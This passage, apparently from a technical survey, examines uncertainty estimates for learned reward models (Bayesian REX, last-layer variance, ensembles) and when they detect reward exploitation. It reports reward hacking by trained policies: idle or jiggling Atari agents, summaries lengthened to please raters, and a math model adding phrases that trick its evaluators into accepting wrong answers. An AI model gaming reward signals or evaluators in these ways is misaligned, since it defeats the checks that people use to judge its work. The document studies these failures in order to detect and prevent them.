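Older Bayesian methods needed an optimal policy for every proposed reward, which for an Atari game took more than ten hours of GPU training per sample. Bayesian REX needs only the rankings. Because the head is linear, evaluating a policy under all the sampled rewards takes one matrix multiplication.

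If the 5th percentile is high, the policy gets a high return under at least 95% of the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues caution that the 5th percentile is a safe lower bound only if the encoder learned good features, the random walk ran long enough, and the rankings were accurate.

### A test with policies that do nothing

They tested the bound on four policies, A to D, trained on the true game score for increasing lengths of time, and on an idle policy that takes no action. Idling is a natural way to exploit a learned reward, because if the reward is slightly positive in every frame, an agent can collect a lot of it by surviving without playing.

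The idle policy scored zero points in all five games. The table compares the idle policy with policy A, the weakest of the four. The last two columns show the 5th percentile divided by the length of the run.

| Game | Mean: A | Mean: idle | 5th percentile: A | 5th percentile: idle | Per 1,000 steps: A | Per 1,000 steps: idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 17.1 | 102.5 | 7.9 | −1,557.1 | 5.8 | −15.6 |
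| Breakout | 1.5 | 41.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Enduro | 324.7 | 245.9 | 48.2 | −31.7 | 14.5 | −9.5 |
| Seaquest | 24.3 | 2,471.6 | 10.8 | 842.5 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Space Invaders | 45.1 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 3.8 | 37.4 | 7.5 |

Using the 5th percentile instead of the mean changed how the idle policy ranked against A in only one of the five games, Beam Rider. There, the idle policy had the highest mean of the five policies but by far the lowest 5th percentile, so the 5th percentile was useful as a warning about the high mean. In Enduro and Space Invaders, both measures ranked the idle policy below A. In Breakout and Seaquest, the idle policy had a higher 5th percentile than A.

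### How much of the warning comes from run length

The Beam Rider result looks less impressive once we account for the length of the runs. The idle policy survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps, while policy D, the best of the four, lasted 2,965. The gap between the mean and the 5th percentile was 1,659.6 for the idle policy and 26.1 for D, a ratio of 64. But the idle policy's run was 34 times as long. Per step, the gap was 0.017 for the idle policy and 0.009 for D, a ratio of about 1.9.

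Length has this effect because a run of T steps with average features φ̄ has a return of T(w·φ̄), so both the mean and the 5th percentile scale with T. In Beam Rider, the idle policy's 5th percentile was about −0.016 per step, which became a very large negative number over 100,000 steps. In Seaquest it was about +0.008 per step, which the same multiplication made into a very good bound.

Dividing by length would have put the idle policy below A in all five games. In Beam Rider, the means would have been enough to rank them without the 5th percentile, since the idle policy's was 1.0 per 1,000 steps and A's was 12.5. In Seaquest, the means were nearly equal (24.7 and 22.5), and the 5th percentile separated the two policies only slightly. But dividing by length also removes a real sign of skill. In Beam Rider, policy D lasted more than twice as long as A because it played better.

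Brown and colleagues saw the same problem when one of them recorded different styles of play in Space Invaders. A run spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored no points, but it lasted 938 steps and had a 5th percentile of 39.0. A run that shot only every other column of aliens scored 315 points, lasted 728 steps and had a 5th percentile of 25.9. When they compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the shooting run correctly ranked higher, but only slightly (15.0 versus 13.8).

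They also ran an equal-length test on a real exploit, a Beam Rider policy produced by an earlier version of their method. The policy stayed alive without scoring by jiggling its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes.

| First 2,000 steps of Beam Rider | Mean | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| Policy trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
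| Exploiting policy | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

Both the mean and the 5th percentile correctly put the exploiting policy last. But they put the policy trained on the learned reward first, although it scored less than a third as many points as the policy trained on the true score. Its 5th percentile was higher than the mean for the policy trained on the true score. This is a common risk when the same reward model is used to both train and evaluate a policy. Training favours behaviour that the reward rates highly, and the sampled heads share the encoder and rankings behind that reward, so they may all overrate the same behaviour.

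### A good policy rated as risky

In Breakout, the best policy had the lowest bound. Trained on the most probable reward, it scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. The policy's predicted mean was 98.2, but its 5th percentile was −370.2, far below the idle policy's 1.0. Dividing by length doesn't help, because the result is still −42 per 1,000 steps.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the reason is a lack of evidence about the top layers of bricks, which no demonstration had reached. The rankings left open the possibility that a player should hit only the lower layers. The disagreement among the heads was therefore justified, but choosing policies by their lower bound would have meant rejecting one that scored more than 12 times as many points as the best demonstration.

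Something similar may have happened in Enduro. A good human run scored 177 points and had a 5th percentile of −113.2, compared with −31.7 for the idle policy over about the same number of steps. The two figures may come from separate sampling runs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Adding ranked runs

A person can resolve these disagreements by ranking a few more runs. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one run of the 401-point policy, ranked above all 12 demonstrations, and one idle run, ranked below them. They then repeated the sampling without retraining the encoder. The 401-point policy's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5.

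In Seaquest, adding only a 3,000-step idle run, ranked below the other demonstrations, lowered the idle policy's mean from 2,471.6 to −321.7 and its 5th percentile from 842.5 to −578.2. The error was therefore in the head, since the frozen encoder had evidently kept enough information to separate idling from playing. The original rankings had never compared the two.

However, an engineer relying on the bound would not have known to add that run, because the bound made the Seaquest idle policy appear safe. The policy's predicted mean was a better clue, at 44 times that of policy D. An engineer could watch the runs with the highest predicted returns as well as those with low bounds.

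Rankings also require some runs that are worse than others. Brown and colleagues tested what happens without them in small grid worlds with four known features, so encoder quality could not affect the results. They gave Bayesian REX only optimal demonstrations, with random runs ranked below them. With 30 demonstrations, the resulting policies fell short of the optimal return by 0.034 on average, the same as with 20. With 30 ranked random runs instead of demonstrations, the shortfall was 0.006. An engineer with only successful demonstrations can therefore generate worse runs for comparison, but runs that really vary in quality provide more information about the reward.

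### Dropout and separately trained networks

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with two other ways of getting a spread of rewards. One was dropout, which randomly switches off half the weights in the last layer. They drew 50 dropout patterns and used each as a different head. The other was an ensemble of five networks, each trained with its own encoder. Each cell in the table gives the 5th percentile for policy A, then for the idle policy. The scales differ between methods, so only comparisons within a cell are meaningful.

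| Game | Bayesian REX | Dropout | Five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 / −1,557 | −1.5 / −3,386 | −120 / −5,644 |
| Breakout | 0.5 / 1.0 | 5.2 / 3,912 | −506 / −95,987 |
| Enduro | 48.2 / −31.7 | 398 / 850 | −138 / −3,876 |
| Seaquest | 10.8 / 843 | 49.5 / 10,479 | −321 / −28,210 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 / 3.8 | 0.8 / −8.6 | −137 / −312 |

Dropout ranked the idle policy below A in two of the five games, Bayesian REX in three, and the five networks in all five. Brown and colleagues note that, in theory, dropout's spread need not shrink as data accumulate, so it may not measure epistemic uncertainty at all.

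The five networks did best on this test, but their average prediction also put the idle policy last in every game, so their disagreement did not change the result. They ranked the real policies poorly. In Beam Rider, policy D had a lower 5th percentile than A, and in Seaquest, the networks' mean prediction put A first although it scored the fewest points. The networks also trained without the self-supervised losses that Bayesian REX used, so the comparison cannot show whether separate encoders explain their better result on this test.

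### The variance of one state's reward

An engineer who wants a warning for a single state can use the variance of its reward across the sampled heads. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the sampled weights, then

Var[r(s)] = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s).

With the encoder fixed, the variance of r(s) = w·φ(s) comes from uncertainty in w. It is often called last-layer variance because w is the network's last layer. The variance is large when φ(s) points in a direction in which the data provide little information about w.

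We can calculate it exactly for the gripper. Suppose someone has labelled the 11 demonstrated states with their true reward, which equals x when the gripper holds the object. Assume the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that before seeing any data, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The head has a constant term as well as a weight for each feature. Bayesian linear regression then gives these rewards at the goal:

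| Encoder keeps | State | Mean reward | Standard deviation | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x only | Full gripper | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| x only | Empty gripper | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| x and y | Full gripper | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| x and y | Empty gripper | 0.99 | 0.71 | −0.18 |

If the encoder keeps y, the heads agree about success but disagree strongly about the empty gripper, because the data determine only the sum of y's weight and the constant, while the empty gripper's reward depends on the constant alone. The mean reward for the empty gripper is still wrong, at 0.99 instead of 0, but the large standard deviation correctly indicates that it could be far off.

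If the encoder keeps only x, every sampled head gives the full and empty grippers the same reward, so the two rewards have the same variance and 5th percentile. The low standard deviation is misleading because it makes the empty gripper's reward look as well supported as the reward for success.

The variance formula for this regression doesn't include the labels, because Σ depends only on the features of the labelled states, the noise and the prior. Last-layer variance is therefore closely related to the Mahalanobis distance and, like that distance, would flag a new tablecloth if the encoder recorded its colour.

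Rankings require more care than labels, because comparisons between equally long trajectories in which the gripper never lets go place no limit on y's weight or the constant. Suppose such comparisons have determined the weight of x exactly but left y's weight with a variance of 1. Ignoring the constant, the reward for a full gripper at the goal (x = 1, y = 1) has a variance of 1, while the reward for an empty one (x = 1, y = 0) has a variance of 0. The formula would flag success and clear the failure. The remedy is to measure the variance of the difference between a state's reward and that of a demonstrated state s₀:

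Var[r(s) − r(s₀)] = (φ(s) − φ(s₀))ᵀ Σ (φ(s) − φ(s₀)).

With the full gripper as s₀, the empty gripper has a variance of 1 and success has a variance of 0. But if the encoder keeps only x, the difference in features is zero, so the variance is also zero.

### Last-layer uncertainty for language models

Language reward models usually have a linear head too, so the same calculation applies. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of a response with last-layer features e as

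U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), where M = λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over every response in the preference data, λ is a small constant that makes M invertible, and b sets the width of the interval. An engineer computes M⁻¹ once, after which calculating the interval for each new response takes very little computation.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the reward error is at most U plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network and a further technical condition on its training. The constant covers the difference between the trained encoder and an ideal one. It is the same for every response, so they drop it when comparing responses, and U therefore contains no information about where the encoder is wrong. They justify focusing on the head by arguing that language models learn general features from huge amounts of text, while the head learns only from the preference data. That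 argument is much weaker for an encoder trained on a few hundred similar robot videos.

To test U, the researchers used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the "true" reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on its judgments, with 30% of the labels flipped, and then trained a policy on the smaller model without a Kullback–Leibler penalty. U rose as the gap between the learned and true rewards grew. On a summarization task, disagreement among three separate 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well than U did, and using five models did not fix this. The result is encouraging, but any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with the gap, because the gap also rises during training.

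They then trained policies on human preferences, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each response's uncertainty. GPT-4 and human evaluators compared the results with those of ordinary training. The penalized policy won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 27% on a dialogue task, and won 50% and lost 30% on summarization. With 200 dialogue prompts, the dialogue result is 67 wins to 54 losses, a difference that could easily be chance.

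AdvPO searches for the single most pessimistic head for the whole policy instead of penalizing each response separately. Suppose a policy spends half its time in a state with features (1, 1) and half in one with features (1, −1), and only the second weight is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. Each state's reward then has a standard deviation of 1. But any head that overestimates the reward in one state underestimates it in the other by the same amount, so the policy's average reward has no uncertainty. The lower bound in Bayesian REX also lets such errors cancel, since it applies one sampled head to the whole run.

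AdvPO beat the penalty on individual responses by 36% to 24.5% on dialogue and 67% to 30% on summarization. But it also measures rewards relative to reference answers. These may account for much of its advantage, since AdvPO beat a version without them by 74% to 17% on summarization.

### Several heads on a shared encoder

Instead of sampling heads from a formula, an engineer can train several from different random starting weights. In the gripper example with x, y and a constant, the data don't constrain the difference between y's weight and the constant, so training never changes it and each head keeps the difference it started with. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the heads' outputs for the empty gripper differ by about 0.71, as in the Bayesian calculation. If the standard deviation is 0.02, they differ by only 0.014 on the same data. The size of the disagreement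 therefore depends partly on the spread of starting weights the engineer chooses.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, built an ensemble of ten reward heads on Gemma-2B, a small language model. They first trained the whole model with one head, then froze everything except that head, added nine more heads and trained all ten. The heads have 20,480 weights in total, and storing the ensemble takes about 9 GB, compared with 90 GB for ten full models.

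The heads often gave different rewards to the same response. For the preferred responses in four groups of test prompts, the variance of the reward across heads ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, and under the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% preference. The difference in reward between two responses also varied widely across heads, so constant offsets between the heads can't fully explain the variance.

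Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in training. The random starting weights may explain much of it. At the learning rate they used, each weight could move by only about 0.01 over the 2,060 updates, which is comparable to typical starting values for a layer of this size. If the starting weights do explain much of the disagreement, the heads would still disagree in directions where longer training on the same data could have brought them into agreement.

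They used the variance to strengthen the penalty for departing from the original policy on uncertain responses. They trained 80 small GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with a standard penalty. Only 5% of the policies trained with the variance ended up worse than the original policy, compared with 29% of those trained without it, and the average true rewards were similar. But multiplying a penalty by variances of 3 or more also makes it much stronger overall. Without a control with an equally strong constant penalty, the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from knowing which responses were uncertain.

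### Comparing methods in *RewardUQ*

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty on the same data. Two keep the encoder frozen and use either a Bayesian linear head or 20 small nonlinear heads. The other two also adapt the encoder. One trains eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a network's layers, and the other uses dropout in a fine-tuned language model.

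For the linear head, the uncertainty for a response with feature vector z is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is λI plus the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because H uses differences, it represents the information in comparisons more faithfully than the matrix M of Zhang and colleagues. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, the comparisons contain no information about its weight, but using M would still give that weight low uncertainty.

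The nonlinear heads also need two penalties. One keeps each head close to its random starting weights, so that the heads stay different. The other keeps rewards centred on zero. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't affect the preference training loss, so without this penalty two heads could predict the same preference for every comparison but give every response different rewards, which would look like disagreement.

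Each method gives a response an interval of plausible rewards, and a comparison counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The paper's main score rewards confident correct answers and penalizes confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and CT and CF are the numbers of those that were confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 40 of them confidently, and 20 wrong, 4 of them confidently. Its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. If it were confident about everything, its score would be 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40, so the measure can favour a model whose intervals never express doubt. An engineer who wants to catch bad rewards should look at the confident errors separately.

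The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the nonlinear heads on one of the three training datasets. Predicted preference probabilities were usually within 0.10 of the observed frequencies on average. The nonlinear heads became much less reliable on the largest model (32 billion parameters).

The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice of head. With an encoder from a general language model, both frozen-encoder methods did worse than the two that adapted the encoder. The frozen-encoder methods did much better with an encoder from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. These results come from a fixed set of test comparisons, not from optimizing a policy that could exploit the reward model's errors. They suggest that an engineer with a weak encoder would gain more by improving it than by sampling heads better, though few robotics projects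 have close to 26 million comparisons to train on.

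## Measuring uncertainty in the encoder itself

To estimate uncertainty in the encoder, an engineer can train several encoders separately, fit a reward head on each, and measure how much the rewards disagree. Sampling reward heads on one frozen encoder cannot reveal what that encoder discarded. An encoder ensemble can flag a wrong reward only if its members respond differently to whatever the demonstrations held constant. The demonstrations don't produce that difference, so it has to come from another source, such as the random starting weights or data from outside the task.

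### Four encoders and an empty gripper

Take the linear encoder φ(s) = ax + by + c again, trained to predict progress, and let its output be the reward. Every demonstration has y = 1, so any encoder with a = 1 and c = −b fits perfectly. Suppose four training runs without weight decay end with different values of b:

| b | Reward at the goal, full gripper | Reward at the goal, empty gripper |
|---|---|---|
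| −0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.41 |

The ensemble members assign exactly the same reward to success but different rewards to the empty gripper, so the ensemble flags the empty gripper. But their average reward for it is still 1, and no member gives the true value of 0. The disagreement shows only that the demonstrations did not determine this reward.

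Training never changes b − c, just as it never changed the corresponding difference in the reward heads, so the values of b come from the starting weights. Each run ends with c = −b, which makes b half the starting difference. These four runs must therefore have started with b − c at −1.2, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.0.

Weight decay removes that difference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, each step multiplies b − c by 0.9999. The standard deviation for the empty gripper falls to 0.15 after 10,000 steps and to 0.003 after 50,000. By then b is close to 0 in all four encoders and the flag has disappeared, even though no new data arrived and the reward is as wrong as before. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink only when data arrive, so anyone using this kind of ensemble should check whether the disagreement between members depends on how long they trained.

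Like last-layer variance, the ensemble would flag a new tablecloth if the encoders had an input for its colour, because their weights on that input would also keep their random starting values.

### What can differ between members

| What differs between members | Can it expose a property that never varied in the demonstrations? |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes, until weight decay erases the differences |
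| Resampled demonstrations | No, because y = 1 in every resample |
| Training objective | Only by accident, because no loss on the recorded frames depends on how φ responds to y = 0 |
| Architecture | Only by accident, through the way each network extrapolates |
| Pre-training data | Yes, if the property varies in that data and the encoder keeps it |

Resampling is still useful for a different error. It shows how precisely the data determine the weight on x, which they do constrain.

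Ensemble members may agree even when their encoders keep y. If weight decay also applies to the reward head, the head puts almost no weight on y, because it can fit the demonstrations without y, and every member gives the empty gripper a reward of about 1. Sampling several heads on each encoder fixes this. Bayesian REX does the same with a single encoder. The total variance of a reward is then the average variance within members plus the variance between the members' means.

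Suppose one of four encoders keeps y and the other three keep only x. In the Bayesian regression on the gripper data, heads on the encoder that kept y gave the empty gripper a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.71, while heads on an encoder that kept only x gave 1.00 and 0.06. The four means are almost identical (their standard deviation is 0.004), so comparing one prediction per encoder would miss the problem. The total standard deviation is √((0.71² + 3 × 0.06²)/4), or about 0.36, which is six times the standard deviation for success.

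### Ensembles that share one pre-trained model

The early evidence on real reward models comes from language tasks. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble from several copies of one pre-trained language model. They gave each copy a new random final layer, then trained all its layers on its own random half of a set of human comparisons of summaries.

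To measure error exactly, the researchers trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Resampling the data made no significant difference. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 of about 93,000 comparisons to label, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on a random choice.

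Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model. They did not test this with separately pre-trained models, and they measured error on ordinary summaries rather than on the output of a policy that had exploited the reward.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, later ran into the same problem with ensembles that need less compute. They trained several low-rank adapters on one language model and found that different starting values alone gave poor uncertainty estimates. They added a term that pushes the adapters' weight matrices to span more independent directions. This may help in general, but the term doesn't specifically increase diversity in directions that matter for the reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which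 ensembles of adapters resisted exploitation better than ensembles of linear heads, which fits the idea that ensemble members need to differ in their encoders.

### Separate pre-training runs

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspicion about shared pre-training directly. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs used the same objective and text corpus and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which part of the corpus each run saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

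On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more when responses were selected for high reward. Given the same 16 responses, two models from different pre-training runs ranked different ones highest more than half the time. A model's top-ranked responses also got lower scores from models with a different pre-training run than from models with the same one.

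The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. On a summarization task with the largest models, they averaged each ensemble's rewards, picked the highest-scoring of several summaries, and compared it with a summary from the original policy. The chosen summary won 90% of comparisons when the ensemble's members came from different pre-training runs, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model not trained on those preferences also rated the ensemble from different pre-training runs higher on this task, but its judgments showed more exploitation after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model's had.

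Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores from their average should help if the members disagree more on bad responses. In these tests, it usually did no better than the plain average, apart from small gains with the smaller models on summarization.

Policies still exploited the ensembles. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the human data were formatted as lists, but about half of the policy's responses were lists after it was trained against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely. All five ensemble members gave higher scores to these changes.

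Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a policy can move to responses so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction. The error with summary length is more like the overshooting bowl than the empty gripper, because the data did contain a weak trend, which each encoder learned and each head extrapolated.

### Members from different model families

Those five pre-training runs used one corpus and one architecture, so an obvious next step is to combine models from different developers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that such models still differ after training on the same preferences. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". The same developer used the same preference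 data to build a reward model on Meta's Llama, which favoured "Freedom".

In their own training runs, the gap between the two families narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly close the gap, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. This confirms that a small fine-tuning set does not erase all the differences left by pre-training, and a few hundred demonstrations should erase even fewer. Architecture and pre-training data varied together in these tests, so the results do not show which was responsible.

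Making an ensemble more varied does not guarantee that its members will disagree about an exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems. Four models from different families, including the one in training, each estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these estimates. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

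With the single evaluator, the model learned to repeat its final answer and add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". With four, it again found templates that led most of the evaluators to accept wrong solutions. Giving the evaluators the true answer to 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. The experiment averaged the evaluators' outputs without penalizing disagreement, but a penalty would have done little against templates that worked on most of them.

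*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three vision-language models voted on whether an animation met its description. After the largest policy was trained, people agreed with the models' judgments 86.9% of the time, and the researchers found no clear evidence of exploitation. They also asked 4 to 12 questions about each animation, so voting alone may not explain the result.

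### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of ensemble members' scores alone can detect an error they all make. Each member's score is the true quality plus an error, rⱼ = q + eⱼ. Adding any amount h to q and subtracting it from every eⱼ leaves all the scores unchanged. If four encoders all give the empty gripper a reward of 1, the true reward could be 1 with no error, or 0 with an error of 1 in each. Distinguishing these cases requires outside information, such as a human label.

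They also derive how much averaging helps. Suppose J members have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ. Then

variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With four members and σ = 1, raising ρ from 0 to 1 increases the variance of the average error from 0.25 to 1 but lowers the disagreement from 0.75 to 0, so disagreement is lowest when the ensemble is least reliable.

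A group of J members is as good as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members, which is σ² divided by the variance of the average error. Afrin and Shihab measured this number as about 1.5 for a group of four language reward models. That implies a ρ of about 0.56, at which eight members would be as good as 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number only as good as 1.8. The measured value may be too low, because they had to use another learned model as the standard of quality, and any noise in that standard looks like an error that all the members share.

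*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found something similar with language models that judge answers. Nine of them were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling reduces exploitation when the members' errors are unbiased and independent, and warns that members fine-tuned from one base model may not meet that condition. The practical gains are modest. When Afrin and Shihab used reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to mathematics problems, averaging five models instead of using one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Penalizing disagreement among the models was not clearly better than plain averaging. The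 model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems, which left little room for any method to outperform the others.

### Encoders that preserve distances

Another approach trains a single encoder so that different inputs keep different features. For some positive constants L₁ and L₂, the encoder should satisfy

L₁‖s − s′‖ ≤ ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ L₂‖s − s′‖.

The lower limit rules out feature collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

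Spectral normalization and residual connections together enforce these limits layer by layer. Spectral normalization rescales a layer's weight matrix so that the layer stretches distances by at most a chosen factor c. This sets only the upper limit, since the layer can still shrink distances to zero. Residual connections provide the lower limit by adding a layer's input to its output, h(u) = u + g(u). If g stretches distances by at most a factor c < 1, then h changes them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Over ten layers with c = 0.5, distances can change by a factor between about 0.001 and 58, so the guarantee becomes loose in deep networks.

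An engineer can instead apply the gradient penalty from adversarial imitation to the whole encoder, as (‖∇φ‖ − k)², where ∇φ is the gradient of the features with respect to the input. This takes more computation because training has to differentiate a gradient.

In the gripper example, the gradient is (a, b), with length √(a² + b²), and fitting progress requires a = 1. With k = 1, the best solution is b = 0, the same collapse as before. With k = √2, the penalty forces b to be 1 or −1, and the empty gripper's reward becomes 0 or 2. The encoder now responds to y, but the demonstrations do not determine the sign of b. An ensemble could expose this even with mild weight decay, since members with opposite signs disagree strongly. If each sign is equally likely, all members share a sign one time in eight in an ensemble of four, and one time in 128 in an ensemble of eight.

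Distances are harder to preserve for images, because no continuous encoder can preserve them between all possible images if its feature vector has fewer dimensions than the image, and reward encoders are usually meant to be compact. Pixel distance may also be the wrong distance to preserve. If an object fills 1% of the image and the tablecloth 40%, and every affected pixel changes by the same amount, replacing the tablecloth moves the image √40 (about 6.3) times as far as removing the object.

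Postels and colleagues tested whether such methods estimate uncertainty reliably in image classifiers, using photographs degraded by noise, blur and other corruptions. The table shows the AUROC for using uncertainty to separate wrong classifications from correct ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

| Method | Constraint on the encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
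|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network's own confidence | None | 0.782 | 0.762 |
| Dropout | None | 0.866 | 0.818 |
| Ensemble of full networks | None | 0.850 | 0.824 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | 0.833 | 0.788 |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | 0.673 | 0.635 |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | 0.773 | Training failed |

SNGP and DDU use the same constraint, but SNGP takes uncertainty from the classifier's predictions, while DDU measures how unusual the features are. Unusual features are a poor guide to wrong predictions, and a reward model can likewise score an unfamiliar state correctly. On simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing, and SNGP did about as well as an ordinary network. This favours giving a reward model a distance-preserving encoder and measuring uncertainty in the head, rather than scoring the features alone.

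Strengthening the constraint didn't reliably help either. In tests on rotated handwritten digits, stronger regularization clearly improved calibration only for a method that makes the network reconstruct its input. In *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) found that reconstruction improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but made the uncertainty harder to interpret close to the training data, where many of a policy's early mistakes are likely to be.

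### Last-layer and full ensembles

Training many encoders takes a lot of compute, so it matters how much a full ensemble improves on several heads sharing one encoder. Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) compared the two on image classification in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, with ten members each. They trained a small network on five kinds of object and tested whether disagreement among the members could detect five other kinds, as well as photographs of house numbers.

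Heads that share an encoder tend to become alike. One remedy is to push their weight vectors apart. Gillis and colleagues propose giving each head a small extra layer and penalizing correlations between the outputs of those layers.

| Method | Variance between members on familiar images (× 1,000) | AUROC, new objects | AUROC, house numbers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | None | 0.623 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
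| Ten heads, weights pushed apart | 0.05 | 0.644 | 0.679 | 0.135 |
| Ten heads, outputs pushed apart | 9.3 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.090 |
| Ten full networks | 22.1 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.035 |

The full ensemble had much better calibrated probabilities, but it was only slightly better at detecting new objects despite using ten times the compute, and the single network's confidence did better on house numbers. Pushing the members' outputs apart restored much of the variance between them but made detection worse. An engineer therefore can't judge an ensemble by how much its members disagree.

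The quality of the encoder mattered more. With a stronger frozen encoder and a different set of unfamiliar images, the same two kinds of head reached 0.843 and 0.858 on the images closest to the training data. A nearest-neighbour score on the same features did better than disagreement among heads, reaching 0.887. Gillis and colleagues also point out that diversity among heads cannot undo feature collapse.

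Their penalty would not help with the empty gripper. It acts on how each output varies around its average over the training data, where any contribution from y would be constant and so cancel out. The heads would learn different representations of x but could all still ignore y. Full networks would have the same problem if weight decay removed their response to y.

### How to validate an encoder ensemble

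Since neither variety nor disagreement guarantees detection, an engineer has to test the ensemble on behaviour whose true outcome is known:

1. Collect exploits. Train policies on earlier versions of the reward, confirm the failures with a simulator or a person, and stage others, such as an empty gripper at the goal. A run like the nut-placing policy of Gumbsch and colleagues, whose learned reward rose although it never succeeded, is a good source.
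2. Keep these exploits out of every design choice, including the number of members, the weight decay and the threshold. Hold back whole types of exploit, because near-copies of one failure make the test too easy.
3. Collect good behaviour that the demonstrations lack, such as successes by another route or on a new tablecloth.
4. Set the threshold on demonstrations that no member trained on, for whole episodes.
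5. Measure the detection rate for each type of exploit and the false-alarm rate on the good new behaviour.
6. Repeat the measurement with one, two, four and eight encoders, and with cheaper alternatives such as sampled heads on one broad encoder. Compare the detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, alongside training cost and time per step.
7. Train a new policy against the ensemble and check its behaviour independently of the reward.

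The last step matters because training can lead a policy to states where all the members are wrong together, as happened with Xu and Denil's walking policy, and a fixed set of old exploits may not include such states.

Small samples limit what the test can establish. If the ensemble detects all of 20 independent exploits, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If it detects all of 50, the upper bound is 6%.

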